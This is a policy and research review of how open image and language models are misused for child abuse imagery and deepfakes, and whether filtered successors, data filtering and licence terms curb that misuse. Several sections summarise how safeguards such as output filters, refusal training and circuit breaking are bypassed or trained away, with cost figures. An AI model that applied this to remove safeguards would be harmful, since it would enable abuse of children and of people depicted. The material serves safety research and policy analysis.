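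All of a model's misusers could abandon it at once without noticeably changing its total downloads. Suppose 10,000 of the 6 million monthly requests for Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from people who each downloaded it once a month to make abusive images. If they all switched to another model, the count would fall by less than 0.2%.

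## What investigations of misuse show about which versions are used

The people safeguards are meant to stop are too few to show up in download totals, so investigators have looked for them directly. Some have studied forums where offenders share child abuse imagery, and others have counted the models that hobbyists upload for making deepfakes. The two groups seem to favor different models. In 2024, offenders making child abuse imagery still mostly used derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5. By the end of that year, people making celebrity deepfakes were moving quickly to Flux, a newer model from another company.

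### Offenders' use of Stable Diffusion 1.5

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint study by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, examined how offenders were using open image generators. It came out in June 2023, eight months after Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a month before SDXL.

Thorn supplied the measurements, from a sample of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. Photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files that people shared there. About 66% of the AI images in the sample looked photorealistic. When Thorn updated the analysis for its 2024 case study, photorealistic AI images still made up around 1% of the files, but the share of AI images that looked photorealistic had risen to 82.8%.

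Thorn reported in 2023 that offenders were widely using Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 2024 it found that derivatives of 1.5 were still the most popular way to make abuse imagery in dark web communities. Hobbyists had trained these derivatives further on explicit images of adults, and some offenders had then trained them on abuse images.

The case study does not report how many communities or files Thorn sampled, how it chose them, or how it identified the models. It does not give the share of offenders who used each model either, so "most popular" could mean 90% of offenders or 35%. Thorn also wanted hubs to remove 1.5, and for several months it advised the campaigners who questioned Hugging Face about the model. But it knows these communities far better than most outsiders do, and it reports that other organisations found similar trends.

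Offenders may have chosen Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it was popular, so the finding does not establish that they chose it for its lack of safeguards. It was the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face in August 2024. SDXL had been available for more than a year by then and made better pictures, but it had not replaced 1.5 in these communities.

Offenders may have stayed with 1.5 partly because hobbyists kept improving its derivatives, which let them get more convincing images without changing base models. Some of the rise in realism could also have come from a minority who had already switched.

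### Whether a cleaner base model would have helped

Thorn judged that if the original developers had cleaned their training data and followed other good practice, the effect would probably have been limited unless the hobbyists who trained the model further had done the same. It acknowledged that such predictions are difficult. Individuals and informal groups, rather than companies, had made most of the derivatives that offenders favoured. They have less to fear from bad publicity than companies do, and Thorn saw no consensus among them that AI-generated abuse imagery is harmful.

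There is also a market for altered models. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 requests that Civitai users posted between October 2023 and January 2025, each offering a reward for fulfilling it. Most of the activity concerned tools that get models to make things they weren't trained to make. About 43% of the requests included example images that Civitai rated as adult material, and 323 asked for deepfakes of real people. Requesters paid the reward in 84% of cases, so someone whose model lacks a function may be able to pay a hobbyist to add it.

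Hobbyists could have trained explicit content back into Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, which were filtered, but few did. They had little reason to make the effort while 1.5 was freely available, and many more might have tried if every open image generator had been filtered. Their inaction therefore doesn't refute Thorn's judgement, because it doesn't show what would have happened if Stability and Runway had filtered 1.5 from the start.

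Thorn still considers cleaner training data essential. It argues that using abuse images in training revictimises the children in them, and that realistic synthetic images make it harder for investigators to find children who need help.

### Deepfakes of real people and the move to Flux

Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* compares Flux variants with Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. The researchers searched for image models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in their names and left out those with few downloads. On Civitai they included only LoRAs. They read each model's name and description to decide whether it was meant to depict a real person, and checked the name for signs that the model was meant for sexual content.

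| | Stable Diffusion variants | Flux variants |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants for deepfakes | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Deepfake variants: all downloads on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |
| Deepfake variants: one month's downloads on Hugging Face | 2,280 | 75,632 |
| Sexual variants: all downloads on Civitai | 305,355 | 424,176 |
| Sexual variants: one month's downloads on Hugging Face | 412,207 | 291,279 |

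On Civitai, the download totals for Stable Diffusion and Flux deepfake variants are almost equal, but the Stable Diffusion variants had been accumulating downloads for about two years and the Flux variants for about five months, so the Flux variants were gaining downloads about five times as fast on average. For sexual content in general, Flux was ahead on Civitai, while Stable Diffusion still led on Hugging Face.

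The number of new celebrity models on Civitai also jumped in August 2024. The release of Flux is a much more likely cause than Runway's takedown of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came only at the end of that month and did not affect Civitai.

People making deepfakes may even have switched sooner than other users. Around the time of the study, the 1.5 base model still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 1.1 million for the main version of Flux. This comparison is rough because automated requests probably inflate the figure for 1.5.

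The researchers attribute the appeal of Flux to its better images and the low cost of adapting it. Someone who wants pictures of a particular celebrity loses little by switching from 1.5 to Flux, because an adapter can produce the likeness on Flux too. In the earlier inequality, this is a large gain in quality for a small loss.

The study probably overstates Flux's lead over Stable Diffusion. In 2023, people uploading Stable Diffusion adapters had little reason to put "SD" in the names, since most other adapters on Civitai were also for Stable Diffusion. The name search found only 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai, although the site had 34,439 with the "Celebrity" tag. If most of the models the search missed were for Stable Diffusion, the true total for Stable Diffusion would be much higher.

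The study also combines every version of Stable Diffusion, so it can't show whether Flux took users from 1.5 or from SDXL. In the Civitai counts by Kamachee and colleagues, SDXL led the 1.x versions in explicit images but not in explicit derivatives.

Flux came from a different company, and the deepfake variants in these counts are all altered versions, so the shift to Flux was not a case of a safer successor displacing an older model. The deepfake figures do not include people who used the original Flux model without an adapter.

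### Child abuse imagery in 2025 and 2026

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation with legal permission to search for and assess child abuse imagery. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that open models remain offenders' "tool of choice".

Members of the dark-web forums that the Foundation monitors warn each other against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear the operator could identify them, and some forums ban people who try to use such services. In January 2026 one offender posted 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok, but the Foundation could not verify this. Better hosted models have therefore not drawn these offenders onto monitored services, although Eiras and colleagues had suggested they might.

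The Foundation removes model names from the offenders' comments it publishes, so readers can't tell whether 1.5 is still a favourite. The comments do show that offenders follow new releases. One complained that a better tool always appeared just as they had learned to use the last one. The Foundation also notes that some newer models don't need the add-ons offenders once relied on. If so, future misuse may depend less on altered derivatives and more on what developers release.

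Video has changed most. Internet Watch Foundation analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. According to the Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and open video models became much more widely available in 2025. Users are most likely to leave an old model when they want something it can't do. Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own makes only still images, so offenders needed other software for these videos.

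Kamachee and colleagues studied which open video generators people were using for explicit material in general, as a proxy for abusive use. In autumn 2025 they compared ten recent families of models. They divided each family's share of explicit material by its share of ordinary material, once for model listings and once for videos. A ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in explicit material than in ordinary material.

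| Video generator | Model listings on Civitai and an archive of it | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 2.33 | 0.17 |

For two of the three models, the listings and the videos lead to opposite conclusions. LTX-Video accounted for just 1% of the explicit videos, although the listings alone would suggest that people favoured it for explicit material. Counts of Stable Diffusion and Flux derivatives have the same problem, because one derivative may produce a million images and another none.

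Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the explicit videos but also 91% of the ordinary ones, so its general popularity explains most of its lead. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from all the training data for Wan 2.1. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filtering was not a strong safeguard, but Alibaba published no details and did not answer their questions. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters for video models, and the video counts do not separate the original Wan from its altered versions.

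### People who never choose a model

Many misusers rely on "nudify" websites and apps, which produce fake nude images from ordinary photographs, instead of downloading a model themselves. In an analysis cited by Kamachee and colleagues, the social media research company Graphika found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. According to IEEE Spectrum, many such services ran on open image generators, probably including Stable Diffusion.

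The operator of such a service chooses the model, and its customers may not know which one. If the operator switches to a newer model, all its customers switch at once, as ChatGPT's users did when OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. An operator whose old model still satisfies customers may have little reason to change it. Kamachee and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers. Studying dark-web forums therefore reveals little about which models are used for much of this abuse.

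### What offenders would have used without 1.5

Even within offender communities, investigators see only some of the activity. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2023 study of AI-generated images covered one dark-web forum for one month. Offenders also keep models on offline devices and exchange files over encrypted networks that the Foundation cannot monitor. Image files sometimes contain a record of the model that made them, but many have lost that record. Offenders who leave the record in place or discuss their tools openly may use different models than more careful offenders do.

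None of these investigations showed what offenders did after losing access to 1.5. Runway's takedown could not show this either, because the model remained easy to get. Without 1.5, offenders could have used version 1.4 or, later, adapted SDXL or Flux. Some might have given up, especially in 2022 and early 2023, when they had fewer alternatives. By 2025, removing every copy of 1.5 would probably have prevented much less abuse than it would have two years earlier.

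Investigators could measure whether offenders are moving away from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2025 the Foundation's analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum. Each adapter fits only certain base models, so analysts could sort many of these files by model family, such as Stable Diffusion 1.x, SDXL or Flux, even if the images carried no record of their origin. An annual count on the same forums would show whether the share made for 1.x was falling, but it could not reliably distinguish adapters made for 1.5 from those made for 1.4, which has the same structure.

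## Experiments on whether a safer successor stays safer

Moving people who misuse an old model to its successor prevents harm only if the successor's safeguards last. Researchers have therefore measured how much harmful output a safeguard prevents, and how much work it takes to remove that safeguard once people have the weights.

### What remains once a user has the files

An output filter, like the classifier released with the first Stable Diffusion, is a separate program that blocks some of what a model produces. Users can run the model without it.

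Refusal training changes a finished model's weights so that it declines certain requests. Users download this safeguard with the model, but people can remove it from open weights quickly and cheaply. Tse and colleagues warn that customising a model with ordinary, harmless data can also weaken its refusals, so a company may unintentionally publish a less safe derivative.

With training-data filtering, the developer removes unwanted material before training, so the model never learns from it. A user who wanted the model to know that material would have to teach it, because there is no safeguard to switch off.

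| Safeguard | Where it is | Once a user has the files |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | In a separate program | The user can leave it out |
| Refusal training | In the weights | It lasts until someone trains it away |
| Training-data filtering | In what the model never learned | It lasts until someone supplies the missing material |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says separate filters are still useful. They can prevent accidental harm and stop unsophisticated misusers, and other developers can build them into their products.

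### Filtered and unfiltered image models

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts from a public test of inappropriate output. Many of the prompts did not mention nudity. An automatic detector found 796 images with exposed body parts from 1.4, the immediate predecessor of 1.5, and 417 from 2.0. Version 2.0's new text encoder may account for some of this 48% fall.

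*Selective Amnesia* (2023) reports results for version 2.1, which had a looser filter, on the same prompts. It also reports results for 1,000 images from each model, all made from a single prompt asking for a naked person. The detector counted body parts, so one image could add several to the total.

| Exposed body parts detected | Version 1.4 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,703 test prompts: all parts | 809 | 555 |
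| 4,703 test prompts: female breasts | 295 | 154 |
| 4,703 test prompts: female genitals | 23 | 14 |
| Prompt for a naked person: female breasts | 1,389 | 685 |
| Prompt for a naked person: female genitals | 453 | 201 |

The totals in the first row include armpits and feet, so they fell by only 31%, while the more explicit categories fell by 39% and 48%. The detector also made mistakes, such as labelling men's chests as women's. Even so, version 2.1 clearly could still produce nudity, and often did when directly prompted for it.

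Explicit output from the 2.x versions fell by only about half in the tests, yet Kamachee and colleagues found hardly any explicit images from 2.x on Civitai. The detector only recorded whether a picture showed bare skin, so people who make explicit images may have found the 2.x results too poor to use. They may instead have avoided 2.x for the same reasons as everyone else.

Gandikota and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative to filtering. They trained the finished 1.4 model to steer away from nudity, which cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, well below the figure for 2.0. They argued that users could not get around this change because it was in the weights. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that people with the skill to train a model can often reverse changes that suppress a concept inside it. One safeguard can therefore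 remove more unwanted content at release than another and still be easier to undo.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) concludes that even a perfect filter offers "no protection" once an image model's weights are open, because people with few resources can restore what the developer removed.

### Deep Ignorance

The evidence for filtering is stronger in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. It used public multiple-choice questions on related topics, such as virology, as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

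To build the filter, the researchers had another language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The strong version removed any document that contained at least two of the terms, which took out 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the weak version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back, so that stage lost only about 5%. Both steps together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

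O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The baseline model learned from unfiltered data. For comparison, they also applied circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful topics disrupt its internal processing. They tested it alone and with extra training against simulated attacks.

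A model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46% on the full set of questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test, in which models judged each possible answer separately. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores further.

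So filtering had no clear advantage in the models as released, but it did once O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This matters for derivatives because most people who customise a model are not trying to remove its safeguards.

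The filtered models did no worse on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the filter also removed a lot of harmless text, which could have effects that standard tests miss.

Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, and models with both safeguards withstood several kinds of attack better than models with one. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

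This weakness is serious for a model that can search the web. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. Filtering reduces risk most when the information is hard to find or piece together.

The experiment was also limited by its models, which were small, had not learned to hold a conversation, and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might have succeeded sooner. They also say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, because someone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

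### Results from 2026

In later experiments, filtering consistently weakened models in the chosen subject, and it weakened larger models more. The results differ on how long the effect lasts.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content from the training data as a stand-in for dangerous content, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. The model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access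 Control*, tested models of up to 5 billion weights and also found that the performance gap widened with model size for the removed abilities, while it stayed small for the others.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how weak the model was before anyone tampered with it. Rathi and Radford tested how long the weakness lasted by training their models on medical text until the models caught up with the unfiltered one. They compared filtering with unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Token filtering took 13 times as much text to undo as unlearning, but document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had also filtered whole documents and found a more than tenfold advantage over a different set of safeguards.

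Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, obtained even lower figures for filtering alone. They also tested a stronger method. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression during training |
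|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, suppression raised the number of tokens required about 20-fold, with little change in general ability. But 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel, and even 2.09 million is about 0.01% of the text used to train that model.

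The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 3,000 times as much further training as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models. Much of this gap probably arises because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, before it learns enough facts to answer difficult questions. Glarou and Jaggi also trained their models on far less text, so their unfiltered model knew less medicine and was easier for the filtered models to match.

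*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected other tasks. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost ability. This took more computing power for larger models, but it cost no more than about $80 even for the largest, which had 3 billion weights.

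Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle. Creating the harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000, and they think dangerous material could be much harder to assemble.

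### Why filtering lasts longer for some subjects

A filter may last longer when the material it removed is harder to replace, which would help explain these results. Explicit pictures are easy to find, so filtering them out of an image model's training data gives little lasting protection. Expert knowledge that few people have written down is much harder to supply. Medical articles and protein sequences are specialised but widely available, which fits the low costs in the 2026 experiments.

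Some unwanted behaviour doesn't depend on specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make another group's models harder to tamper with. They suggest that a model can be abusive without knowing any particular facts, but can't explain a laboratory technique it has never encountered. Casper and colleagues similarly report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity. They add that it has also failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Readers can therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered the data unless they also have details and test results.

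The UK AI Security Institute named training-data curation as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. The other was auditing a model with full access to its weights, including testing what it can do after tampering. The institute described its ratings as its technical staff's best guesses. Several of its researchers had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, and it made the ratings before the less encouraging results of 2026, some of which also came from its staff. Its judgement about curation may still be right, because a safeguard that costs $80 to remove can be better than the alternatives.

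### What this means for the old version

In the earlier inequality, a user switches when the gain in quality (G) exceeds the value of the function the developer removed (R) plus the cost of switching (C). If users can alter the successor, they can either give up the removed function or restore it at a cost K. A user then switches when G exceeds C plus the smaller of R and K.

In the invented example, G was 5 points, C was 2, and R was 10 for the users who stayed. If restoring the function takes away 1 point, these users gain 2 points by switching. Use of the old version falls, but the misusers among them continue with a better model, so displacement has done little to reduce misuse. If restoring it takes away 8 points, they would lose 5 by switching, so they stay with the old version. The old version is then the weak point, and restricting access to it could do more good than it would if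 the successor were easy to alter.

K is also lower for most people than these experiments suggest, because they only need to find a copy that someone else has already altered. K stays high only if nobody who would share an altered copy can undo the safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them. They judged the risk to be low because better open-weight models were already available. But a durable safeguard in one model may protect little by itself. In this case, anyone who wanted the missing knowledge could download the unfiltered model instead of trying to restore it in a filtered one.

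The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers who stop distributing a harmful model can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. *Deep Ignorance* gives some reason to think ordinary users would accept one, because its filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Stable Diffusion 2.0, by contrast, had trouble with ordinary pictures of people. Biologists might still object, since filtering in these experiments often removed some of the models' knowledge of harmless biology.

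None of these experiments measures adoption. The researchers decided which model to run in each test, so nobody had to choose between an old version they already used and a safer new one. A developer could test this choice by releasing filtered and unfiltered versions of an otherwise identical model and tracking which one people built on. But if many people preferred the unfiltered version, the developer could not recall it.

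## Licence terms and legal powers to withdraw a model

A developer can't delete other people's copies of a model, but it can try to forbid their use through the licence or with a government's help. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Almost two years later, after several newer versions had been released, 1.5 was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face.

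### The update clause in Stable Diffusion's licence

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022), which lets anyone copy, modify and distribute the model but forbids certain uses, including exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice.

Clause 7, "Updates and Runtime Restrictions", reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the licence ("remotely or otherwise"), update the model electronically, or modify its output. It also requires the user to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

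The licence reserved the right to restrict or update copies of the model remotely, but the licensor had no connection to the copies through which to do so. The program that loads the weights can run offline. The right to restrict also covered only use that broke the licence, so the licensor could not use it to stop an artist from making pictures that complied with the licence on an old version.

The duty to update applied to everyone, but it was vague. The licence does not define "latest version". Runway had published version 1.5, and Stability trained 2.0 from scratch with a different text encoder, so a user could argue that 2.0 was a different model. Someone who found 2.0 worse at drawing people could also argue that reasonable efforts did not include switching to it.

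The consequences of ignoring the duty are also unclear. The licence grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy the model, subject to its other terms. A user who sues over patents in the model loses the patent licence, but no general clause ends a user's rights after a breach or requires anyone to delete the files. To enforce the duty, the licensor would have had to persuade a court that staying on 1.5 was a breach and that the breach deserved a remedy. Nobody monitored which version people ran, so the licensor would not have known whom to sue.

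The duty to update was even weaker for derivatives. Anyone who published one had to include a copy of the licence and pass on the list of forbidden uses, but could otherwise set different terms. The maker of an anime derivative, for example, could arguably release it without any duty to update.

### What later licences kept

The RAIL Initiative, which promotes licences of this kind, says the update duty was intended for critical failures. BigScience, the research project that wrote an earlier version of the licence, wanted to require users to move to a repaired version if a model turned out to be dangerous in an unforeseen way. But some people in the AI community objected that the clause could force users to pay for every update, even to a worse model.

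Stability released Stable Diffusion 2.0 under a revised licence that removed the duty to update. The same release gave users of 1.5 a filtered version to move to. The licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*, dated 24 November 2022, keeps the right to restrict use remotely but no longer mentions updates. The licence for StarCoder, an open-weight model that writes computer code, also kept the sentence on remote restriction, according to ScanCode LicenseDB.

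Several newer licences include a duty to delete the model. The table compares the licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Meta's Llama 4 Community License, Google's terms for Gemma 3 and the Stability AI Community License, which covers Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Model | When the developer can end the licence | What the user must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No general termination clause | Nothing specified |
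| Llama 4 | If the user breaches it | Delete the model and stop using it |
| Gemma 3 | If the user breaches it | Delete all copies and derivatives, and stop using and distributing them |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | If the user breaches it | Delete the model and derivatives, and stop using them |

None of these developers can end a licence just because a safer version has come out. A company that complies with the Llama 4 licence can keep running its copy after Meta has released a newer model to replace it.

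The termination clauses could apply to people who strip out a model's safeguards. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, describe badLlama, a derivative of Llama with the safeguards removed, and judge that it plausibly violates Meta's licence. Meta could end the licence of badLlama's makers and demand that they delete their copies, but it would still have to find everyone who had downloaded it from them.

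Developers may also write termination clauses for reasons unrelated to safety. One commenter in *For Approval*, a 2026 mailing-list discussion of the new OpenMDW-1.1 model licence, argued that the licence's termination clause would make it harder for people to sue AI developers over training data.

California law requires some AI providers to revoke licences in certain circumstances. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes the state's AI Transparency Act, which requires certain providers to put a hidden marker in generated content. If a provider learns that a licensee has altered the provider's system so that it can no longer add the marker, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This applies only to that kind of alteration, and only if the provider knows about it.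 The law itself requires the licensee to stop, so that duty doesn't depend on the licence alone.

### A proposal for revocable licences

Microsoft released its WizardLM 2 model in April 2024 under the standard open-source Apache licence, but soon deleted it because the company had skipped a test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not take back the permission it had given them. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to argue for a new kind of licence.

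Under the proposal, a developer could require every user to move to a newer version, accept new restrictions on use, or stop using the model. The licence's name would include an M for "modifiable", as in M-Apache, so that users knew about these powers in advance. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on notice of the change.

Gagnon and colleagues give the example of a model that analyses how people move, released to help prevent accidents at work. If its developer learned that others were using it for mass surveillance, by identifying people from their walk, it could ban that use. If the model could be abused in too many ways, the developer could revoke the licence entirely. In either case, users would get 30 days to comply.

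The proposal includes limits meant to stop developers from abusing these powers. A developer could use them only in good faith, and only to fix a shortcoming, prevent harm to society or avoid legal liability. It would have to treat similar users alike, and could not use the powers to hurt a competitor or to start charging for a free model.

The main objection is that open licences are supposed to be irrevocable. The Free Software Foundation, which promotes software that users can freely run, study, change and share, holds that these freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". Gagnon and colleagues point out that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not list irrevocability among its criteria. But its criteria do forbid discrimination against fields of use, so a developer that added a ban on surveillance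 would still seem to violate them.

The principle is also practical, because a company may avoid building a product on a model that someone else can take away. Gagnon and colleagues accept this but reply that many companies already design their products to work with several language models and can replace one. This reply is less convincing for an image generator like Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose users have collected add-ons that work only with that model. Gagnon and colleagues also think that some developers would release models they would otherwise have kept private.

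Even with such a licence, the developer would have no technical way to enforce a revocation. Gagnon and colleagues note that the system behind Hugging Face and similar sites has no "kill switch", and that copies don't send information back to the original page. They suggest that users could sign up for a newsletter announcing changes, or that hubs could send notices automatically. But the maintainer of a derivative may have abandoned it years ago, leaving nobody to pass on the message.

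A revocable licence would probably have mattered most for mirrors. If the licensor had been able to revoke the permission that let volunteers re-upload Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face would have had a clear reason to remove their copies. Revocable licences can only help with future releases, however, because a developer can't make a licence revocable after granting it.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

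Gagnon and colleagues assume that open licences are enforceable contracts. Henderson and Lemley doubt that American courts would uphold most restrictions on AI models. As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear evidence of misuse.

A licence normally works because copying someone's work without permission is illegal, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. But developers probably don't own a copyright in model weights. American copyright protects works by human authors, and an automated process produces the weights. Copyright also excludes anything purely functional, which may include a list of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output.

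A developer might instead claim copyright in the program that runs the model. Henderson and Lemley accept that this code may well qualify for copyright, but users can load the weights with a different program.

Without copyright, a developer could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from its official page must click to accept the terms. But people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may never have agreed to anything. This seriously weakens contract claims over old models, which people increasingly get from mirrors.

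Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that would in effect create a copyright where none exists. In a 2022 case, the lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius did not own the songs, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim because it amounted to an attempt to control copying. Courts in other parts of the country have been much more willing to enforce such contracts, so the outcome could depend on where a developer sued.

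Developers have tried sending copyright notices, which cost less than suing. After copies of Meta's first LLaMA model spread in March 2023, Meta sent notices to people hosting them. It eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

The RAIL Initiative also treats going to court as a last resort. It advises developers to talk first to the person breaking the terms, and then to ask the hub to remove the model. This might work against someone who has published a derivative on Hugging Face, but not against someone who uses the model privately. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a commentary on the licence's wording, questions how far the licence's drafters meant to pursue unethical users rather than express ethical concern.

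Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. A public authority can enforce such a ban without owning a copyright or having a contract with the offender. They cite the San Francisco City Attorney's lawsuit against the operators of websites that used altered open models to make intimate images of people without their consent.

### Whether licence terms stay with copies

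In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) analysed the licences of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that developers were increasingly restricting how people may use their models. They argue that tools for tracking compliance are urgently needed. Researchers still mostly measure whether the licence label stays the same as people build on a model, which is easier than measuring compliance.

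*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compares 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face in which one model derives from the other. The licence labels differed in about 15% of the pairs, and the changes tended to be from restrictive or commercial licences to looser ones. For instance, Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. Yet when a Gemma derivative's label changed, the new label was most often Apache or MIT, licences that lack Gemma's restrictions on use.

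Many of the other 85% of models had permissive licences to begin with, so that figure is not the share of restrictive licences that survived.

Licence labels change much more often when someone builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, 2025) searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, for software that used popular models. They checked that each program ran the model instead of only mentioning it in a comment, and compared the program's licence label with the model's. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with AI-specific licences had a licence of the same type. Across all types of licence, 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

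*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. An AI-specific label was kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder's licence forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped its label. The two studies used different samples, so the rise from 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't show that compliance improved.

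These figures probably overstate how often people break the terms, because a programmer can put their own code under a permissive licence and still include the model's licence in a separate file. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked labels instead of legal status. They could also trace only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training data.

Someone who installs an application labelled with a permissive licence may not know that the model inside it comes with restrictions. Records are also poor for models that have permissive licences themselves. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 3.2% of these came with both the full licence text and a valid copyright notice. If a developer wanted to revoke a licence or tell users to update, many users would have no document connecting their copy to the developer.

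None of these studies measured whether people obeyed a duty to update or delete.

### Expiry dates and locks

A developer could avoid relying on users to comply if the weights stopped working after a certain date or needed regular permission to run. But weights can't check the date or contact a server themselves. The program that loads them has to do it, and a user can remove the check or use another program, as people switched off the safety classifier that came with the first Stable Diffusion.

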